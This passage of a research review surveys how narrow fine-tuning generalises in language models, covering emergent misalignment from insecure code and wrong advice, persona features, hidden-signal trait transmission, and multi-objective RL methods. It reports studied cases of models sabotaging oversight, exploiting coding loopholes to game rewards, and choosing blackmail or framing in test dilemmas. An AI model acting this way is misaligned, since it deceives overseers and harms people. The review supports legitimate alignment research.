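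To measure it, they asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and had a judge model rate how harmful each answer was. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50 percent in the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for security flaws, for example for educational purposes. Since the example answers were the same with and without the request, Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content. Models they trained to comply with harmful requests did so but did not become malicious in other conversations, whereas the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests.

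### What kinds of training have this effect?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, more so than training it on insecure code. Correct advice did not have this effect. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than glaring ones.

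All of these example answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, so GPT-4o might have picked up traces of those instructions. To check this, Wang and colleagues used RL on o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded inaccurate ones. It still became misaligned, especially in a version without safety training.

Emergent misalignment does not require safety training. Betley and colleagues found it in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained before its narrow training. They caution that the exact rate is uncertain, because the model answered every question with code and it was sometimes hard to tell insecure code from a malicious answer.

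But the effects of bad training don't always spread this far. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to exploit loopholes in real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on wrong answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

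How often the shift shows up also depends on the format of the question. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue thousands of number sequences, and trained new models on the results without the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666. The new models gave misaligned answers most often when a question had the same format as the training data. Asking for answers as Python code also raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had otherwise seemed unaffected. A test in one format can therefore miss a shift that appears in another.

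### Good behavior can spread too

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a model on beneficial traits. They generated realistic conversations by combining 15 traits with 12 subjects, such as law, education and engineering, and wrote grading criteria for each conversation. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier is real, and the criteria reward the model for withdrawing the claim. These conversations made up 5 percent of the RL data, and a control model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

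The model trained with the beneficial-trait data did better than the control on 44 of 53 outside tests, significantly so on 30, and did significantly worse on three. It did better on 14 of the 16 tests drawn from real user traffic, but the average gain on those 16 was only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53.

A second model was trained in beneficial behavior using only conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. On a test made of coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. On questions like those of Betley and colleagues, the score rose only from 0.84 to 0.88, which could be chance. Although the training covered only health, its criteria still rewarded beneficial behavior in general, so the results are good evidence that a disposition carries over from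 one subject to another, but weaker evidence that changing one disposition changes others.

To test whether the conversations alone caused the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven, so the gains came from the rewards.

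Refusals explain some of the gains. On the alignment tests, the refusal rate was 23.9 percent with beneficial-trait training and 13.2 percent without it. When the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused, beneficial-trait training still raised scores on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measured the trained traits. Based on the published scores, the average gain on the other 13 was 0.061, and the gains on tests of scheming and of deception in the model's reasoning almost disappeared.

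Some of the broad improvement may also come from greater general ability rather than better dispositions, because many alignment scores rise with capability. The beneficial-trait model scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on software engineering tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues take these gains as evidence that the training did not damage the model's capabilities.

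### Is there a common factor behind alignment tests?

Jagadeesh and colleagues chose this kind of training partly because scores on different alignment tests were correlated across OpenAI's models. They scored 13 models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores 10,000 times, 95 percent of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation is weak but unlikely to be chance. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance, accounted for 28.2 percent of it, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 percent in the shuffled data.

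Some tests appear to be closely linked while many others are not, so the results do not show that all the tests measure one thing. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.107, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 32 × 0.107 = 4.4, or 13 percent of the total variance. The observed share was 28.2 percent. Chance raises the share when there are only 13 models, but the uneven links between tests seem to raise it too. Tests of deception, factual accuracy and harmful sycophancy were among those that contributed to the component, but two tests of reward hacking, meaning cheating to get a high score, did not correlate strongly with each other.

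After the researchers removed the effect of general capability, the average correlation fell to 0.063, while the first component still accounted for 28.8 percent of the variance. The component from 32 tests weakly predicted how the models would rank on the remaining one, with an average correlation between forecast and result of 0.288, or 0.165 with capability removed. Release date could still be a common cause, because OpenAI may have trained its newer models for more of these goals.

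### Can good training protect a model from later bad training?

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how much the scores fell.

| Test | Model before RL | Model after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Broad misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.46 | 0.07 |
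| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behavior | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became worse at health advice, but the damage spread much less in the model with beneficial-trait RL. On average, the model before RL lost 1.1 points on the three other tests for every point it lost on the health tests, while the model after beneficial-trait RL lost only 0.4. In terms of the breeder's equation, the two models had similar direct responses, but the correlated response was much smaller after beneficial-trait RL.

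However, the researchers point out that this comparison is confounded. They used a model from before any RL as the control, when the proper control would be the model with an equal amount of ordinary RL. Any long RL run might make a model harder to corrupt, whatever it rewards.

In a related test, a prompt to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the average score on five health tests by 0.25 in the model trained with ordinary RL and by 0.12 in the model trained with beneficial-trait RL. The proper control, a prompt to act as a careful adviser, raised both scores by about 0.09. Beneficial-trait training therefore made the model more resistant to harmful prompts without making it less responsive to good ones.

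### Does training select a character?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an explanation that covers both the good and the bad cases. Pretraining text contains the words of many real and fictional people, and a model has to imitate them to predict the text. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, who answers the user. Each training example is evidence about that character. If a certain kind of person would give this answer to this request, training makes the Assistant more like that kind of person, including in ways the example does not show.

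A hypothetical calculation using Bayes' rule shows how this could produce emergent misalignment. Suppose the model starts with a 98 percent probability that the Assistant is helpful, 1 percent that it is careless and 1 percent that it is malicious. The helpful character leaves a security flaw in 1 percent of its programs, while the careless and malicious characters each do so in 50 percent. If the user asks for a flaw, all three include one.

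| | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| After one insecure program | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| After two insecure programs | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| After two insecure programs that the user requested | 98% | 1% | 1% |

This matches the control run in which the user had asked for security flaws. It also shows that the training data can leave the character ambiguous. Either a careless programmer or a malicious one could write insecure code, which may be one reason the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers only some of the time.

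Harmless examples also support the idea. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained to use outdated bird names also said the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Glaringly wrong advice should suggest a joker more than a villain, and Wang and colleagues found that training on glaring errors produced more absurd or satirical answers than training on subtle ones. The duck experiment by Hahm and colleagues is stronger evidence because the researchers invented the character. Training a model on science explanations in the duck's style made it discourage friendships only if it had already read that the duck does so.

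One finding is hard to explain by the choice of a character. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187 (the section on murder in California's penal code). Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, although ordinary numbers give no hint of a malicious author. Shared parameters are a more natural explanation. If two models start out nearly the same, training one to copy the other's answers on any subject can move its parameters toward the other's, which also changes its behavior on other subjects.

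The persona selection model is also easier to apply after an experiment than before it. When Claude Opus 5.5 forecast side effects for Hunter and colleagues, the theory that training selects a persona did not clearly improve its forecasts. When a model does something no human character would do, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute it to the model's limited ability to play the character. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the theory explains.

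### Persona features inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept. The search took three steps:

1. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased the most.
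2. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000.
3. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment without making the answers incoherent.

The most powerful feature, which they call the toxic persona feature, was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Some models trained with RL referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

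The researchers changed the feature and observed the effect, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation between test scores. They selected the ten features for their control over misalignment, so that control is unsurprising, but the selection did not require the strongest feature to represent a kind of character. The autoencoder had learned its features from pretraining text, so fine-tuning on bad advice apparently strengthened something the model already represented.

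Still, a single feature can't be the whole mechanism. Nine other features also controlled misalignment, and the model that learned to exploit loopholes became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned. There is no comparable analysis of the beneficial-trait model, so it is unknown whether its gains also depend on a feature that represents a good character.

### Does the link come from pretraining text?

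If characters come from pretraining text, changing that text should change them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training data and described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

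| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus stories and articles about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus stories and articles about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

About 2,800 documents covered the situation in each article question, so for those questions the training was close to training on the test. None of the documents were based on the textbook questions, which makes the drop from 40 to 6 percent on those questions more convincing. The documents about misaligned AI made no difference on these questions.

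Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training to turn them into assistants. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model previously trained on text about aligned AI chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, although it should have done worse if models simply came to behave like the AI described in their training text.

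OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same idea on a model the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, the researchers trained the model on 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues, then trained it to reason about math and code, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the results had the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, documents about aligned and misaligned AI had similar effects, and with either kind the model behaved at least as well as one trained without the documents. When the model worked as an agent, there was no significant difference on average.

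OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the model more sensitive to questions of alignment, which could help it learn good behavior later. It also notes that 340 million tokens of documents may not have been enough. So far, there is strong evidence that pretraining text shapes a model's character in situations like those in the text, but only weak evidence that it does so in everyday use.

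### A persona as a line of least resistance

Schluter found that sticklebacks had diverged mostly along the line with the greatest genetic variance. A persona could be a similar direction in a model. Suppose the response matrix has an eigenvalue of 10 in the direction of general malice and 0.5 in every other direction. A dataset that exerts pressure in a direction 60 degrees away from general malice would then move the model in a direction only 5 degrees away from it. Insecure code and bad advice about cars could therefore exert quite different pressures and still produce nearly the same character.

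The features that increased in all of Wang and colleagues' misaligned models are consistent with this explanation. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about follow-up research, reports that different fine-tuning runs arrive at the same internal representation of misalignment, and that a broadly misaligned model reaches a lower loss than one that learned only the narrow behavior. However, Hunter and colleagues found three factors, so a model probably has several such directions.

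Training also differs from breeding because the purpose behind an example can change its effect. Two breeders who keep the same sheep for different purposes will get the same next generation on average, but the same insecure program affects a model differently depending on whether the user asked for insecure code. The response matrix allows for this, because a different request produces a different gradient. But it means that nobody can work out the selection pressure from the answers alone.

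Text can also link two dispositions without noticeably changing either, as the documents about the duck did. In a flock, by contrast, a new genetic correlation requires a change in the genes the animals carry.

Knowing a model's persona can also help predict traits that nobody has measured, which the G-matrix can't do. Someone who knows that a model has taken on a nineteenth-century character can guess how many states it will say there are. A G-matrix for bird names and spelling would contain no information about that answer.

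The breeder's equation predicts a response in proportion to the pressure, but emergent misalignment may have a threshold. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure before the model became misaligned. The threshold may partly come from the measurement, since the test counted only answers that were bad enough. In their own runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the probability of misaligned choices rose steadily after about 40 training steps, which looks more like a gradual shift.

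### When training stays narrow

Good behavior often doesn't spread as readily as bad behavior seems to. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model took the unethical action in 22 percent of cases. They fine-tuned it on several datasets.

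| Training data | Size in tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts ethically | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI's ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test eventually almost eliminated the unethical actions, but it did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit. The model trained on advice to users did best in that audit, even though its training data looked much less like the test. Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus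 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The persona selection model can explain the difference between the datasets. Many kinds of character would turn down an obvious chance to commit blackmail, so an example of refusal is weak evidence about the Assistant's character, while thoughtful reasons are much stronger evidence. But Kutasov and colleagues found their best dataset by trying many variants rather than deriving it from a theory, and some of the results surprised them. Small differences in the data also had large effects. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Without that step, the rate of unethical actions was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. A forecast based only on the subject of the data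 and the intended disposition would have missed this difference.

Good behavior also failed to carry over between settings. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations, and it did not prevent misbehavior when the model used tools and acted on its own. Adding tool descriptions to the chat training helped, although the model never needed the tools. The character also depended partly on its name, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

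Training on documents worked better for Kutasov and colleagues than in OpenAI's test. They trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, which lowered its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a further experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later RL. These documents explained Claude's character and the reasons for its behavior, and the later RL rewarded harmless behavior. In OpenAI's test, the documents described fictional AI systems, and the later training was unrelated to safety. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

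The Bayes' rule calculation suggests one possible reason why good behavior often spreads less readily than bad. If the Assistant is already very likely to be helpful, another helpful example hardly changes that probability, but a few malicious examples can change it a great deal. Beneficial-trait RL may have had more room to improve the model, since the model with ordinary RL scored only 0.41 out of 1 on the trained traits.

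## What happens when several rewards are optimized at once?

Developers usually want several dispositions from a model, so in RL they typically train on a weighted sum of rewards, called the scalarized score. By the covariance law, a small update changes the average of each reward in proportion to that reward's covariance with the scalarized score.

Suppose that, across a model's current answers, helpfulness has a variance of 0.04, harmlessness has a variance of 0.01, and their covariance is −0.015 (a correlation of −0.75). If harmlessness has the weight w and helpfulness the weight 1 − w, the changes per unit of step size are

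change in helpfulness = 0.04(1 − w) − 0.015w

change in harmlessness = −0.015(1 − w) + 0.01w

| Weight on harmlessness | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.0125 | −0.0025 |
| 0.60 | +0.0070 | 0 |
| 0.67 | +0.0033 | +0.0017 |
| 0.73 | 0 | +0.0032 |
| 0.80 | −0.0040 | +0.0050 |

When helpfulness and harmlessness are weighted equally, harmlessness falls because helpfulness varies more, so it dominates the combined score, and helpful answers tend to be less harmless. Both rewards improve only if the weight on harmlessness is between 0.60 and about 0.73.

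The weights work like those of a selection index, and a weight of exactly 0.60 corresponds to a restricted index that holds harmlessness constant. Protecting harmlessness also reduces the sum of the two changes, from 0.010 with equal weights to 0.005 with a weight of 0.67.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) sets the weights by dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding them up, because under ordinary GRPO the reward with the larger variance dominates the update. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, so harmlessness gets a weight of 0.67, twice that of helpfulness. With two rewards, both improve under this rule unless their correlation is exactly −1. With three rewards, one can fall even when no correlation is that extreme. For example, if one reward correlates at −0.6 with each of the other two, its covariance with the sum of the normalized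 rewards is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it falls.

### How often does joint training make an objective worse?

Lu and Jiang compared nine established methods for combining objectives, five that combine the rewards and four that combine the gradients. They tested nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets for math, instruction following, coding, safety and summarization. They calculated nearly all the rewards with simple rules, so errors by a judge model can't explain the results.

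On MATH-500, a set of math problems, each answer received three rewards, each 1 or 0: accuracy for a correct result, clarity for visible step-by-step structure, and conciseness for being shorter than the average of all answers so far in training. Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than noise and more than 15 percent of its range while another improved.

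They tested the nine methods and one of their own on three small models, in 30 runs. Interference occurred in 19 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum caused interference. Using GRPO instead of a simpler RL algorithm raised the count to 21 but hardly changed which models were affected. Larger models differed in the same way. With one method, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 in Qwen2.5-7B-Base and rose from 0.31 to 0.80 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

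RL can also be unstable with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward separately.

| Rewards used in training | Accuracy | Clarity | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

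Accuracy ended 0.059 below its peak when it was the only reward, and 0.141 below a lower peak when all three rewards were used. Most of the larger drop therefore came from training for the objectives together.

The single-reward runs also show large correlated responses. Training for accuracy raised clarity nearly as much as training for clarity did. Training for clarity raised accuracy to about 0.42 at first, but accuracy then fell to 0.13. The pressure for short answers probably caused most of the damage in the joint run. Scores also fell on other datasets as outputs got shorter. As programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens, the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. As summaries shrank from 44 to about 4 tokens, their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

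### When does the covariance predict a decline?

Lu and Jiang checked whether objectives with a negative covariance were the ones that declined. The table shows results for an equally weighted sum of rewards.

| Objective | Training prompts with negative covariance | What happened in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, instruction-following data | 42% | fell by 0.04 |
| Helpfulness, safety data | 29% | rose from 0.390 to 0.717 |
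| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 0% | fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 |
| Pass rate, coding data | 0% | fell from 0.565 to 0.424 |
| Coverage, summaries | 2% | fell from 0.241 to 0.054 |

The sign correctly predicted one decline, predicted another that did not occur, and failed to predict the three largest. Even the correct prediction is weak evidence, because the law uses the average covariance over all prompts, which was slightly positive for helpfulness on the instruction-following data, and because the decline was 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.03 across three runs.

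Lu and Jiang say the law failed to predict the declines because it describes only one small update. That can't be the whole explanation, because if an objective's covariance stays positive throughout training, many small gains should add up to a large one. Some other assumption of the law must also fail, perhaps the assumption that training on one prompt leaves the answers to others unchanged.

For example, suppose every answer the model samples for an easy problem is correct. Accuracy then has no variance on that problem, so only clarity and conciseness guide the update, and the answers get shorter. Because the model uses the same parameters for all problems, its answers to hard problems get shorter too and eventually leave out steps the model needs. The measured covariance of accuracy would never be negative. Lu and Jiang did not test this explanation.

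They did analyze where training ends up, using the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

½ × (length of the gradient)² ≥ μ × (best possible score − current score)

If μ is positive, the gradient can't vanish while the score is still far from its best, so training doesn't get stuck. In this analysis, μ is larger if the model already gives the best answer a high probability, if that answer has a high score, and if the gradients for its individual tokens reinforce each other. This could explain why Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 behaved so differently, but the explanation is unconfirmed because calculating the relevant quantities takes too much compute for modern models.

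### How does COVER protect a declining objective?

COVER, the method Lu and Jiang developed from the law, raises an objective's weight when its covariance gets too low. In each training step, the program does the following:

1. It samples several answers to each prompt and calculates how strongly the update pushes each answer up or down, after clipping.
2. For each objective, it calculates the covariance between the reward and this push, and averages it over the prompts.
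3. It adds the result to a moving average, because a single batch is noisy.
4. It subtracts the moving average from a target chosen in advance. If the average is above the target, the shortfall is zero.
5. It multiplies the objective's weight by exp(learning rate × shortfall).

With a positive target, COVER can adjust the weights before the covariance turns negative. If every objective meets its target, the weights stay the same and training continues as with an ordinary weighted sum.

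The gains depend on the target. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the covariance of accuracy was usually between 0.05 and 0.16. Targets in this range didn't help. Final accuracy was 0.351 with a target of 0.15 and 0.358 with the plain weighted sum. With a target of 0.40, final accuracy rose to 0.435 and the drop from peak accuracy shrank from 0.149 to 0.101, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859.

The covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, from 33 to 74 percent of the total. A fixed schedule of rising weights might have worked as well. In the closest comparison, on the instruction-following data, COVER scored 0.714 on following constraints and a run fixed at COVER's average weights scored 0.676. The timing of the weight changes may therefore matter, but the evidence is weak because the plain weighted sum scored 0.693 with a standard deviation of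 0.039, about as large as the gap between those two scores.

COVER works best when an objective declines slowly. In the coding experiment, it reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090. It did not prevent the summaries from collapsing, because coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, while COVER raised coverage's weight only from 33 to 35 percent. On the 7-billion-parameter model, only a low target of 0.10 reliably helped.

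### Methods that look for a direction good for every objective

Other methods use the gradients of the objectives instead of a single combined reward. They are used to find a Pareto optimal model, one in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If this average is zero, no small step improves all the objectives. Otherwise, a small step in its direction improves them all.

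Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. The gain in each objective is the inner product of its gradient with the update.

| Method | Update | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 0 |
| MGDA | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GAPO | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, point out that MGDA's equal gains are a drawback if one objective is already near its best and another is far from it. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length, which makes the gains proportional to those lengths. Objectives with steeper gradients therefore gain more, and these probably have more room to improve.

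They trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness and scored its answers with two reward models, one for each objective.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Training on either objective alone badly damaged the other. The formula for a realized correlation gives r² = (−13.55 / 7.19) × (−9.54 / 11.27) = 1.6. Since r² can't exceed 1, no fixed response matrix could have produced both side effects. The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, which lowers helpfulness far more than harmlessness requires. Joint training improved both scores (last two rows), so much of the damage was avoidable.

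Safe RLHF, a constraint method, maximizes helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a minimum, much as a breeder might cull every animal below a set standard. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met the minimum, so the weight on harmlessness quickly fell and harmlessness hardly improved.

These results come from one model, and the same reward models supplied the training rewards and scored the answers. To save memory, GAPO used only the gradients of the last layer. Plain MGDA also did much worse in Lu and Jiang's experiments, where accuracy on MATH-500 fell by as much as 0.42 from its peak. In the three models whose gradients they tracked, the objectives' gradients rarely pointed in opposing directions and became nearly perpendicular during training, so a method that resolves conflicts between gradients would have little to correct.

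*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that lets the user set a weight for each objective. Like DPO, RACO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It starts from the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients and searches nearby for a direction that most improves whichever objective would gain least. In a large model, this correction to the weighted sum can go too far toward an objective the user cares little about. RACO therefore limits each objective's share of the correction to the weight the user gave it.

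Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summaries of Reddit posts, where 60 percent of the pairs were in full conflict because the better summary was also the longer one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the other methods generally improved the favored objective and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. The results on safety data were mixed. In three of the comparisons with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, a judge that put harmlessness first preferred RACO's answers only 43 to 48 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues explain that RACO loses a little harmlessness but gains more in helpfulness.

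### Separate subspaces for separate objectives

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for one objective at a time and tried to stop each round from undoing the last. After training for harmlessness, they split the change in each weight matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much each contributed to the change. They then trained for helpfulness, changing the model only in directions that had mattered little for harmlessness.

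Even a minor direction can affect the harmlessness reward once training strengthens it, so the program tests how many directions are safe to use. It temporarily strengthens the weakest ones, checks the reward, and frees as many directions as it can without changing the reward by more than a set tolerance.

The results for Llama-3 suggest that the method mainly prevents forgetting. After sequential training for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness, the harmlessness rate was 87.3 percent with the method and 52.7 percent with ordinary DPO. Helpfulness (71.6 and 70.9 percent) and truthfulness (66.6 and 67.0 percent) were almost the same. Choosing how many directions to free still involved a trade-off. In another experiment, harmlessness fell from 93.8 to 81.3 percent as the number rose from 12 to 26.

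Perpendicular updates don't guarantee independent behavior. The proof by Lin and colleagues assumes that the safety score curves upward, but near a maximum a score curves downward, so even a step perpendicular to its gradient can lower it. Requiring exactly perpendicular updates may also rule out useful ones, so *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) allows updates in any direction that interferes little with basic goals such as accuracy.

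### Do helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty conflict inside models?

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in the models that supply rewards. They trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on human preferences about one or both. Of the test items that at least one of the two single-goal models judged correctly, the model trained on both goals got 57 percent right on helpfulness tasks and 62 percent right on harmlessness tasks.

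These figures exaggerate the interference. If two specialized models always disagree on a choice between two answers, one of them is always right, so the mixed model is compared with a perfect score. The published accuracies on the 17 helpfulness tasks average 51.3 percent for the helpfulness model and 50.3 percent for the mixed one, so adding harmlessness data lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. However, the harmlessness model was much better at rejecting answers that look helpful but don't follow the instructions, and the mixed model did not pick up this strength.

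The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons that were most active for each objective. Nearly half were the same for both objectives, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some of the overlap may come from neurons that are active for any text. But copying the shared neurons' activity from the helpfulness model into the mixed model shifted its judgments in one direction, and copying it from the harmlessness model shifted them in the opposite direction.

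Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, found a different result in six chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in a text. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell, for example, harmless answers from harmful ones. The heads whose classifiers worked well for one value were mostly different from those whose classifiers worked well for another.

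The researchers compared the directions for different values in heads that represented two of them. The helpfulness and harmlessness directions were partly aligned. The honesty direction was roughly perpendicular to both, although it opposed the harmlessness direction in a few heads.

The choice of data may explain much of the disagreement about helpfulness and harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova took both preferences from a dataset in which the harmless answer is often a refusal. Ma and colleagues took harmlessness from the same dataset but helpfulness from ratings of general answer quality. Ma and colleagues' two directions may be similar because both partly represent how well an answer is written. The models also differ in size, and small reward models may have less capacity to represent the two objectives separately.

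Similar directions also did not rule out a trade-off in behavior. When Ma and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward all six values they studied, its honesty and helpfulness scores each rose 2 points on one dataset, but its harmlessness score fell from 66 to 60 percent. With 200 test questions, that drop could be chance, but harmlessness also fell on a second dataset. Neither study shows how strongly the objectives would conflict in a full training run. The results for Mistral-7B suggest that the conflict is severe if developers train for only one objective and moderate if they train for both.

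### Which remedy suits which trade-off?

A trade-off can have three causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Cause | How to recognize it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards truly conflict | Nobody can write an answer that scores high on both | Choose a compromise or correct a faulty reward |
| The model rarely combines the two qualities | Good combined answers exist, but the rewards correlate negatively in the model's own answers | Add example answers, change the weights or make one reward depend on the other |
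| Training works poorly | The covariances are positive, but an objective still stalls or falls | Normalize the rewards, take smaller steps or stop earlier |

No answer to a request for bomb-making instructions can both comply fully and be harmless. Better optimization can't remove such a conflict, but it can let users choose among compromises. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train one model that takes the desired weights as part of its prompt. Training concentrates on the weights for which the model currently performs worst. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, give a shared network a separate output layer for each objective, and the user decides how to mix the outputs. They report limited interference between objectives.

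Some conflicts come only from how the rewards are defined, not from the dispositions themselves. On the instruction-following data, Lu and Jiang measured helpfulness by counting words, up to 150, while their conciseness reward was higher for shorter answers. A better measure of helpfulness could remove much of that conflict.

If good combined answers exist but the model rarely gives them, this resembles linkage disequilibrium in a herd. Developers can use SFT to train the model on answers that are both helpful and harmless, so that RL can then reinforce such answers. They can also give one reward only if an answer has received the other. *GDPO* (2026) recommends this conditional reward when one objective is so easy that the model pursues it regardless of the reward weights.

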